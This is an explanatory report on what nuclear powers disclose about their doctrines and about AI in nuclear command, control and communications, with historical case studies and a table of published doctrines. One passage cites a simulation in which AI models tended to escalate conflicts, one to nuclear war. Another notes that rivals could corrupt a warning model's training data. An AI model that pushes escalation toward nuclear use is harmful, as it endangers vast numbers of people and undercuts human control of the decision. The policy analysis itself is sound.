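# Transparency about Nuclear Doctrine and Military AI: What Nuclear Powers Disclose, What They Hide and Why

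## Nuclear doctrine, command systems and the AI entering them

A state is transparent about its nuclear weapons when it deliberately releases information about when it might use them and how its forces work. States differ widely in how much they release. The United States publishes periodic reviews of its nuclear policy and cost estimates for its command systems, while Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The question of what to release has become more important since artificial intelligence (AI) began to enter the systems that warn of attack, help leaders decide and carry their orders, because rivals can see even less of that software than of the missiles.

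Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call these five the P5, after their permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

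### Doctrine, declarations and plans

A state's nuclear doctrine is its set of principles, published or secret, for what its nuclear weapons are for and when it might use them. Under American doctrine, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, the weapons are meant to deter attacks on the United States, including non-nuclear ones, and to reassure allies such as Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO.

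Declaratory policy is the part of nuclear doctrine in which a state says publicly when it would or would not use its weapons. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict, a policy known as no first use. The United States has declined to make that promise and prefers calculated ambiguity, or deliberate vagueness about what would trigger nuclear use.

Employment policy consists of the mostly secret plans and orders for using nuclear weapons, and it may differ from what the state declares. For example, Hays notes that an outsider cannot tell which response to a large attack the American strike plans, for decades called the Single Integrated Operational Plan, mainly rely on. The plans have elements of launching on warning, before any warhead lands; launching after the first detonations; and riding out the whole strike and answering later.

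Whether a state leans towards riding out an attack or launching on warning matters a great deal to its rivals. A state can ride out an attack only if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It then has time to check an alarm. A state that plans to launch on warning has only minutes, and a false alarm could start a war. Specialists hope for strategic stability, which Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) define in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* as a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force.

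### The command system and the kinds of AI in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, support the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. American planners hold it to an "always/never" requirement, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* as two conflicting demands. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, in any conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. The American system was not designed as a whole but accumulated from the 1950s onwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some estimates put it at 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, which will cost about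 $154 billion to sustain and modernise from 2025 through 2034. Su and colleagues write that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, so American and Chinese officials discussing "AI in NC3" may mean different things.

They may also mean different things by AI. These systems have been partly automated from the start. In the 1950s the American air-defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors, and by the 1970s warning satellites could automatically pick out the heat of a missile's exhaust from the background. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) classes the Cold War programs as rule-based AI, meaning that engineers wrote the rules. The programs did well with predictable inputs but badly with situations that no rule covered. Planners liked them because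 the same input always gave the same output.

In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing rules, and the program derives its own correlations from them. Deep learning does this with many layers of artificial neurons. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are deep-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They handle a far wider range of tasks than any set of rules, but they can produce confident-sounding errors, and even their developers can only partly trace how an input led to an output. Knowing that a country "has AI in its nuclear command system" is therefore almost uninformative without knowing what kind of AI it is and which step it is used in.

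### One warning, from sensor to launch

The steps below are American because the United States has disclosed more than any other nuclear power. Suppose a rival launches missiles across the Arctic.

Infrared satellites first detect a missile launch from the heat of the engines, within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missiles in mid-flight. An intercontinental attack allows perhaps 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a launch from a submarine close to the coast only a few. Rule-based programs already do much of the work of identifying launches and their trajectories, and human operators validate the results. Machine learning could separate missiles from clutter more reliably, and Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for this. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, could give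 earlier warning by finding mobile launchers in satellite photographs before they fire.

The next step is fusion, the merging of data from different sensors into one picture. Under a principle called dual phenomenology, the American warning system draws on two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. AI of some sort is in use for fusion. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, a program at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) that combines more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators previously had to consult separately. But if one learned model processes both the infrared and the radar data and produces a single assessment, an error in the model can defeat the independence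 that the two sources were meant to provide.

Officers must then judge whether the picture means an attack. In 1979 a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning, and American commanders convened a first emergency conference but did not escalate to the next. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. AI might have helped in both cases by recognising debris, sunlight or a stray tape, but it might also have made things worse. Su and colleagues stress that there have been very few nuclear crises for a model to learn from, and this problem does not shrink as models improve. A system tuned to avoid false alarms is also more likely to miss a real attack, so a government that fears missing one has a reason to accept more false alarms.

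If the warning holds up, a series of secure conference calls brings in the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, US Strategic Command (the command responsible for nuclear forces) and the president. AI could summarise the evidence for the participants or keep the lines open. The one real benefit Hays sees is that clearer warning data would leave more time for more people to talk. He also warns that software that reroutes communications automatically might leave a key official off the call.

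The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communication equipment, and the president chooses from a library of prepared strikes or from options that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. Decision-support tools, which gather, rank or summarise information and options for the people who decide, matter most at this point. A model could rank the options or simulate how the enemy would respond to each. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI, but in 2025 Strategic Command told Congress that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays nevertheless finds no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Saltini cites a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate, one of them to nuclear war. Developers have since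 replaced those models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily under stress, is a problem however good the model is.

Pledges about AI concentrate on the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control is the principle that people make this decision, though states disagree on which steps before and after it the principle covers. "Human in the loop" is a narrower term for an arrangement in which a system cannot complete a given action without a person's approval.

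Once the president has decided, he must prove his identity by reading codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". Hays raises the possibility that anomaly-detection software could strengthen this check. An adversary could also use AI to undermine it by faking a leader's voice. Congress stated as policy in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities.

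The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command then turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it simultaneously by radio, hardened satellites, and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines at very low frequency. Defending these networks is the least contested use of AI in nuclear command. AI could detect jamming or an intrusion and reroute traffic faster than a human operator. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was continuing, although nuclear uses as a whole were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

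At launch, the last step, crews check the message against sealed codes, and no single person can complete the procedure. On most American weapons an electronic lock, the permissive action link, blocks arming until it receives the right code. Older automation has guided missiles for decades. Newer AI could predict which parts of a missile or an antenna will fail, which is a low-risk use. Hays puts AI that executes a strike without human authorisation in his highest risk category, and most analysts would bar it. The locks are meant to slow the process, so a tool that sped up this step would undo part of its design.

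Analysts disagree about how much of this counts as AI "in" NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Mishra and Reiner write that AI tools have been part of nuclear operations for decades. Much of the disagreement is over words, since Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs and sensor-fusion tools that Shanahan appears to leave out. They are close on the more important point, AI's entry into systems next to NC3, such as intelligence analysis and conventional surveillance. Shanahan considers this all but certain, and the Pentagon has already used AI to support intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. An assessment drafted with a language model in an ordinary intelligence office can reach the president's conference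 without anyone on the call knowing how an analyst produced it.

### The trade-off in disclosure

A state that discloses how it uses AI in these systems may reassure a rival, but it may also show the rival where to strike or how to deceive the system. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command system, or reducing human oversight of it, could be destabilising. Su and colleagues describe how a state that worries about falling behind may adopt a launch-on-warning posture to protect its deterrent. A government that could show that a person checks every warning, or that its AI only schedules maintenance, would remove one reason for a rival to adopt that posture. But a rival that knows which sensors feed a warning model also knows which to blind first. If it knows how the model tells a warhead from a decoy, it can build a better decoy or corrupt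 the model's training data. A broad assurance avoids these dangers, but a rival has little reason to believe it.

### Why software is harder to observe than missiles

Outsiders can see a good deal of a nuclear arsenal but very little of its command system. Satellites photograph silo fields and the yards where submarines take years to build, and inspectors could visit bases to check the limits on launchers and warheads set by the 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia. Even the United States keeps secret its rules for certifying NC3 equipment, the official details of its alert levels and the workings of its modern weapon locks. Saltini observes that most information about the five NPT powers' systems is classified, and that there is no simple way to verify a declaration that humans have the final say.

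Secrecy is only one reason software is hard to verify. Satellite images cannot show whether a computer in a command post runs a filter from the 1970s or a neural network. Technicians can replace the program overnight, so an inspector's findings could be out of date the next day. Even full access to a deep-learning model would not show how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried. The code also cannot show whether a person is really in charge, because a program may require an officer's approval and the officer may give it every time.

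Two common ways for states to reassure each other, confidence-building measures and costly signals, work less well for software than for missiles. A confidence-building measure is a step such as a notification, data exchange or visit that lets states check that a rival is not preparing to attack. Advance notice of a missile test works because the other side can watch the test and compare it with the notice, but a software update gives it nothing to watch. A costly signal is a statement or act that a state with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating. Blowing up a missile silo in view of satellites can be a costly signal, but deleting a program cannot, because the state may have kept a copy.

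## Identifying the misperception a disclosure should correct

An official deciding what to disclose about a nuclear force has to begin with a misperception, a false belief that a rival holds about the state's forces or intentions. The official needs to find out exactly what the belief is, who holds it and what they might do because of it. Otherwise, the state can release true facts without changing what the rival thinks. If Chinese planners fear that American missile defences could stop their retaliation, for example, a full account of how the president proves his identity when ordering a launch will not ease that fear.

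Who holds the misperception matters because people within a government rarely all believe the same thing. An idea that alarms intelligence officers may never reach the leader, and an air base commander may load nuclear weapons out of a fear the leader does not share. The harm a misperception could do depends on how its holder is likely to act on it. A government that overestimates a rival's arsenal may waste money on its own arsenal, while one that expects a surprise attack may strike first.

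### Why a false belief can survive a true statement

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) gives the standard account of how such beliefs arise. Officials fit new information to what they already think about another state. They tend to see other governments as more hostile and more unified than they are, so a blunder by one ministry looks like part of a plan. They also find it hard to believe that anyone could see their own country as a threat. A government that has no intention of attacking assumes that its rival knows this, and so it mistakes the rival's defensive preparations for aggression. Its response then alarms the rival further. Jervis thought only some conflicts were spirals of this kind. Some states really are aggressive, and reassurance encourages them. The same evidence often fits both readings.

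James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle that war is destructive, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cause losses worth a to A and b to B. A can then expect p − a from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b leaves both better off than a war would. With even odds and losses of 0.1 each, that is any share between 0.4 and 0.6.

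But A knows its own costs and B does not. If A convinces B that war would cost A only 0.02, B will think the least A will accept is 0.48 rather than 0.4. A has a reason to make this claim whether or not it is true, so B has a reason to ignore it. If the claim is true and B ignores it, B may offer 0.42, which A will reject, leading to a war that neither side wanted. Fearon attributes such wars to states' private information and their incentive to misrepresent it.

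A government that wants to reassure a rival faces the same difficulty in reverse. A state planning a surprise attack would deny it in much the same words as a state planning no attack, so the denial carries little information even when it is sincere. Patient explanation may help with the errors Jervis describes, but it does little about Fearon's problem, because there the rival is reasoning correctly when it discounts the statement.

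### The Soviet war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union faced an American military build-up and a NATO plan to station Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, found the speech in the KGB's Ukrainian files. The search for such preparations was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov became the country's leader in November 1982. In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations abroad to watch missile depots and communications lines, as well as blood banks and the activities of church leaders, and warned that an attack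 might come under the guise of manoeuvres.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) describes a computer model that the KGB also used. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive overall superiority, and they wanted to know when that moment was near. Their model combined some 40,000 weighted items, reportedly the military, political and economic factors that they thought had decided the Second World War. On a scale that fixed American power at 100, they considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45. About 200 employees supplied the data, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received monthly reports. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had based military plans on the figures, though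 it suspected that leaders trained as engineers trusted them too much. The model measured relative strength but not whether anyone in Washington wanted a war, so the link between American superiority and an attack remained the analysts' assumption.

The reporting from abroad had a similar fault. KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was near, but the station sent alarming material because Moscow kept asking for it.

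From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise tested new release procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. According to the board, they flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. American intelligence documents declassified in 2021 indicate that the commander of the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of the alert and did nothing. The board thought this was the right decision but attributed it to instinct, because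 nobody had told the officers that Soviet thinking might have changed.

American analysts mostly thought the Soviet alarm was for show. A CIA paper of December 1983, also published by the National Security Archive, held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated their statements to the contrary as propaganda. This is close to the blind spot Jervis had described. The analysts knew the United States was not going to attack, and the board accused them of assuming the Kremlin thought as they did.

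The board recommended a procedure that is as useful to an official planning a disclosure as to an intelligence analyst. It considered three explanations for the Soviet behaviour: propaganda to stop the new missiles, a power struggle inside the Kremlin, and real fear of a first strike. It argued that analysts should estimate both the probability that each explanation is correct and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought real fear the least likely of the three. But if Washington wrongly dismissed it, the next provocative exercise might set off a Soviet attack, whereas wrongly dismissing a propaganda campaign would have done much less harm. The board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

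The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), rejects much of this, using archives from across the former Soviet bloc. He traces the story that Able Archer nearly caused a war largely to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. The Politburo called an emergency meeting in September 1983 after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use and would have offered the best cover for an attack. According to the board, the alert ended by 11 November. Miles also describes RYAN as a research project in 1983 and says its designers completed its list of indicators only in 1986.

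East German records support Miles's account of RYAN. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), a meeting record by East Germany's foreign-intelligence chief, reports that the KGB had created a dedicated division only that July and was still revising its indicators. But the KGB had also set aside 300 posts for the work, which suggests that some people in Moscow took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously. The board and Miles may partly be using the same name for different things, since the board describes a model that scored national strength and Miles describes a project meant to sort signs of an attack.

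Miles has the better evidence on whether Soviet leaders came close to ordering a first strike. That evidence is weaker on what commanders in Poland and East Germany believed, because Politburo minutes would not show that. Andropov's view also differed from the one people usually attribute to him. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate. He added, "Maybe I am wrong."

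Soviet observers held several separate beliefs, and a disclosure could have had very different chances of correcting each. One was that the United States sought superiority, which American officials said openly. Another was that an exercise might hide an attack. Miles reports that NATO tried to dispel this belief by keeping President Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer, but he cites no sign that this reassured anyone in Moscow. Meanwhile, Soviet intelligence was listening to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release network and expected to recognise a real order, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Moscow could trust this information because NATO had not meant to reveal it.

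The remaining belief was a factual error. Warsaw Pact sources gave the Pershing II a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow with almost no warning. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases in West Germany. Disclosing the actual range might not have corrected this belief, though it looks like the easiest of the three to correct, because a government with a longer-range missile would also have claimed 1,800 kilometres.

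### Whether Russia would "escalate to de-escalate"

In the second case, the misperception, if there was one, was in Washington and led to a new American warhead. Russia's army was in poor condition after the Cold War, and the country's 2000 military doctrine allowed nuclear use against a large conventional attack in situations critical to national security. In 1999, three Russian officers had argued in the journal *Military Thought* that a limited nuclear strike could make an enemy stop fighting, and a large exercise, Zapad-99, had included simulated nuclear strikes. Some American analysts inferred that Russia had a strategy, which they called "escalate to de-escalate", of seizing territory, perhaps in the Baltic states, and then firing one or a few small nuclear weapons to frighten NATO into accepting the result.

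The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review held that Moscow expected a coercive advantage from its larger stock of short-range weapons, and it called correcting this "mistaken Russian perception" a strategic imperative. American planners worried, based on analysts' inferences, that Russia doubted whether a president would answer a small strike with a large warhead. One measure meant to correct that belief was the W76-2, a version of the warhead on Trident submarine missiles with an estimated yield of under 10 kilotons, against about 90 for the standard type. The Navy deployed it at the end of 2019.

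Olga Oliker, in *Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* (2016), doubted that Moscow had any such strategy. The published texts had become more restrictive, and from 2010 they allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if it threatened the existence of the state. Oliker found little in the exercises to contradict them. In 2018 Oliker and Andrey Baklitskiy argued that the posture review had responded to a problem that did not exist. Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, in *Russian Nuclear Strategy and Conventional Inferiority* (2021), attributed the earlier ideas to Russian weakness, arguing that Moscow relied on nuclear weapons when its army could not stop NATO, and did so less as it acquired accurate conventional missiles.

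Other evidence supports a milder form of the American reading. *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management* (2020), by Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds, found that Russian military writers do discuss limited nuclear use as a way to contain or end a war. Those writers mostly place it late in a losing conflict, after conventional strikes have failed, rather than straight after a land grab. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014 that set a lower threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons than the public doctrine did. One criterion was the loss of a fifth of Russia's ballistic-missile submarines. Russia widened its published conditions for nuclear use in November 2024.

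The evidence that Russia planned to seize land and then threaten nuclear war is therefore thin, but it almost certainly had plans for limited first use under some conditions. Analysts could miss the employment policy by relying on declaratory policy, or invent a doctrine by relying on a journal article and an exercise. Russian denials could settle little, because a state that had the strategy would also deny it, and Russia benefited from NATO's fear in any case. The United States did not send a clear signal with the W76-2 either. Radar operators cannot see a warhead's yield, and in 2020 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Moscow would treat any missile launched from an American submarine as a nuclear attack, whatever its warhead.

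### American doubts and Chinese confidence

China has repeated its no-first-use promise for six decades, but many American officials give it little weight. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in 2020 that he could "drive a truck" through it. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, Beijing might consider using nuclear weapons first if conventional strikes threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command system. Chinese writing gives some basis for this doubt. A 2004 textbook for China's missile force discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if a stronger enemy attacks targets such as nuclear power stations or large dams with conventional weapons. China has also expanded its arsenal to about 600 warheads, more than its older policy of a small retaliatory force seemed to need.

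For *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel read the Chinese literature and interviewed Chinese specialists. They judged that China was unlikely to abandon its no-first-use pledge. But the specialists disagreed about whether a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would release it from the pledge, and some saw a benefit in leaving Washington unsure. American doubts are therefore partly correct about when the pledge would apply. There is much weaker evidence that China has a hidden plan to start a nuclear war.

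Their later article, *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), describes a Chinese belief that may be more dangerous. Chinese strategists doubt that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, so they think neither side would start one and expect a conventional war with the United States to stay conventional. American specialists worry more that such a war could turn nuclear by accident, but they are more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. If both governments acted on these views, Beijing could take risks in a conventional war, believing they would not lead to nuclear war, while Washington might consider a small nuclear strike that Beijing would see as the start of an unlimited war.

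China would correct neither belief by repeating its no-first-use pledge. It could answer the American doubt by stating whether a conventional attack on its missile bases counts as a nuclear one, but it would then lose whatever deterrence the uncertainty provides. To correct the Chinese belief, American officials would have to make Chinese planners more worried, for instance by explaining how conventional air strikes on missile units might hit nuclear ones. Officials who think of transparency only as reassurance could easily overlook this kind of disclosure.

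### When the rival is right

Some of the fears in these cases were accurate, so candour could not have removed them. From early in Reagan's first term, American warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, the purpose was to induce paranoia. In the spring of 1983, Navy aircraft practised a bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils.

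The Soviet Navy also had good reason to worry about its missile submarines. The Walker spy ring, which sold American naval secrets to Moscow, had revealed how well the US Navy could follow those submarines on patrol.

Fearon's article also covers this situation. Two governments can know everything about each other and still fight if neither can commit to leaving a later advantage unused. If one state could destroy most of a rival's missiles in a first strike, the rival has to worry about what that state's future leaders might do in a crisis, however honest its present leader is.

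An official can test for a misperception by imagining that the state published its real plans in full and the rival believed every word. If the rival would relax, it holds a misperception that a disclosure might correct. If it would be as frightened as before, the state has to change its plans or forces, or accept that the rival will remain afraid. Chinese worries about American missile defence and precision strikes are partly accurate. American strategy includes damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they can land, and a full account of it would not reassure Beijing.

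### Beliefs now forming about AI

A disclosure could correct the misperception that a rival has automated the decision to launch. Most of the evidence is against this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, argues that the decision to launch is the last one a leader would hand to a computer. The Soviet Perimeter system is the one known partial exception. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of them for nuclear decisions. Published requests are an imperfect guide to secret work, but the finding is consistent with China's reserving launch authority for one man.

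It is also unclear who holds the belief. AI Frontiers traces the preoccupation with automated launches mainly to researchers, policymakers, journalists and film-makers. If each side's generals already think that the other side's leaders would never give up the decision to launch, a pledge not to automate it corrects no misperception among the people who matter most. For this reason, Ford calls the joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, which committed both countries to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, "low-hanging fruit".

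A related belief, that people approve the launch but only rubber-stamp what the software proposes, is more plausible and much harder to dispel. Ford cites reports that an operator using Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-identification program, could sign off on 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. He also cites press accounts of operators accepting one suggestion after another, but cannot tell from outside whether this shows carelessness or better tools. A statement that a human is in the loop does not address this belief, but records of how often officers in exercises reject a recommendation would. Nuclear-weapon states have shown little interest in that kind of detail, and Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) found that they had not held sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice.

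One possible misperception is that AI will expose submarines and mobile missiles, the forces on which most second-strike capabilities depend. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argued that better sensors, data processing and accuracy were already making hidden forces easier to find. Machine learning adds to this by searching satellite images faster than analysts can. But it cannot recover a submarine's sound if the sound never reaches a sensor, and most other signals travel poorly through seawater. How far AI will shift the balance is an open question, and the effect will probably differ between missile trucks on roads and quiet submarines in deep water.

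Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), pointed out that a rival's view of AI's capabilities may matter as much as the capabilities themselves. A state that fears falling behind may move to launch on warning, and according to Su and colleagues, it may also diversify its nuclear forces or put more automation into them. One state's fear for its submarines could thus give its rival a better-founded fear of automated launch.

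Disclosure is least promising here. A state that can track a rival's submarines wants to hide this so that the rival does not change its methods, and a state that cannot may prefer to leave the rival unsure. Both would therefore disclose little, and the rival would be right to distrust what they did disclose. Independent estimates are difficult too. AI Frontiers notes that analysts can count ships and tanks but cannot readily infer battlefield performance from a rival's data centres. It recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Published research on how far away sensors can detect a submarine may help more than official assurances, because a rival navy can repeat the measurements with its own submarines.

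The belief that AI warning systems are unreliable is at least partly true and has a long history. Andropov told a West German politician in January 1983 that a drunken sergeant might be at the American button and that the Americans had fired rockets at flocks of geese. A government may keep a model even after seeing proof that it raises false alarms because, as Su and colleagues note, the fear of missing a stealthy or very fast attack drives governments towards more automation.

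After the training-tape incident at NORAD in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger. In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report on the faults behind that alarm and later ones, and explained that human operators had caught the errors before any irreversible step. Judging by Andropov's remark, Soviet officials seem to have remembered the errors better than the checks. A state could likewise explain what happens after an AI model flags a launch, including which independent sensor has to confirm it and which officers can cancel the alert. This could correct the belief that one bad output leads straight to a launch, though it would not make the model more accurate.

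Ford worries most that a country will mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one, a misperception that would form only during a war. Software that picks targets to win a conventional war may select command posts that also serve nuclear forces, and the country under attack may conclude that a nuclear assault has begun. There would be no time then for a careful disclosure, so any reassurance would have to come from what each side had already published about which targets it would avoid and how it would respond to an attack on its own command system.

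## Deciding what a published doctrine should say

Once officials know which belief they want to change, they usually turn to the state's published nuclear doctrine. Its drawback compared with a private message is that rivals, allies, voters and the state's own officers all read the same words, each group with different worries in mind.

### Why states publish

The oldest reason to publish a doctrine is deterrence, since a threat can only deter a rival that knows about it. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the official English text of Russia's doctrine, states the aim of making a potential adversary realise that aggression would inevitably bring retaliation.

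Governments also publish to calm a rival. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) compares China's white papers of May and November 2025. Both repeat the promise of no first use and pledge unconditionally not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Sometimes the reassurance is a single sentence. In November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on those words in 1985. In March, Thomas Countryman, a former American arms-control official, had doubted that all five P5 states could agree even on that sentence. He predicted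 in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that each would insist on explanatory text that weakened it. The three leaders may have been able to agree because none of them had to change a plan or a weapon to do so.

Allies read doctrine to learn whether the nuclear threat protects them too, while voters and legislators, if they read it at all, want to know what they are paying for. Each French president gives a speech on nuclear deterrence once a term, and Emmanuel Macron used his, on 2 March 2026 at the submarine base of Île Longue, to announce that he had ordered more warheads. French deterrence costs six to seven billion euros a year, about 13 per cent of the defence budget, according to *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026). Fayet judges that the speech preserved a relative political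 consensus despite strong criticism beforehand. A doctrine can also be an instruction to a government's own officials, as in Russia, where it is binding on every federal body involved in deterrence.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them, and in return the P5 undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. These states also want doctrine published, because it is some of the best evidence they have of whether the P5 are keeping that bargain. In the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), twelve states, among them Japan, Mexico, Germany and Nigeria, asked the nuclear powers to make their doctrines public and to report the number, type and status of their warheads.

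### What the nine states have published

| State | Main public text | What the state declares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review (2022); report on employment guidance (2024) | It would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of allies and partners. It will not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT. | Which circumstances are extreme; which attack would bring which response |
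| Russia | Principles on nuclear deterrence (2020, revised November 2024) | Five conditions make nuclear use possible, including a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. | What makes a threat critical; total warheads |
| China | White papers of May and November 2025 | No first use; no use against non-nuclear states; forces at the minimum level that security requires | What the minimum is; total warheads; whether a conventional attack on its nuclear forces would release it from the promise |
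| United Kingdom | Integrated Review (2021) | It would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies. It will hold no more than 260 warheads. | When, how and at what scale it would use them; operational warheads and deployed missiles |
| France | President's speech of 2 March 2026 | The weapons protect vital interests, which have a European dimension. France may fire a single nuclear warning and rejects graduated nuclear war. | What the vital interests are; targets; total warheads |
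| India | Cabinet statement of January 2003 | No first use; massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere; an option to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons | What "massive" means; the size of its "credible minimum deterrent" |
| Pakistan | No single doctrine; official statements and interviews | "Full spectrum deterrence" against India; no promise of no first use | The thresholds for use; total warheads |
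| Israel | None | It will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. | Whether it has any |
| North Korea | Law of September 2022 | Five conditions for use, including an attack on its leaders that it judges to be imminent | How it would judge that; total warheads |

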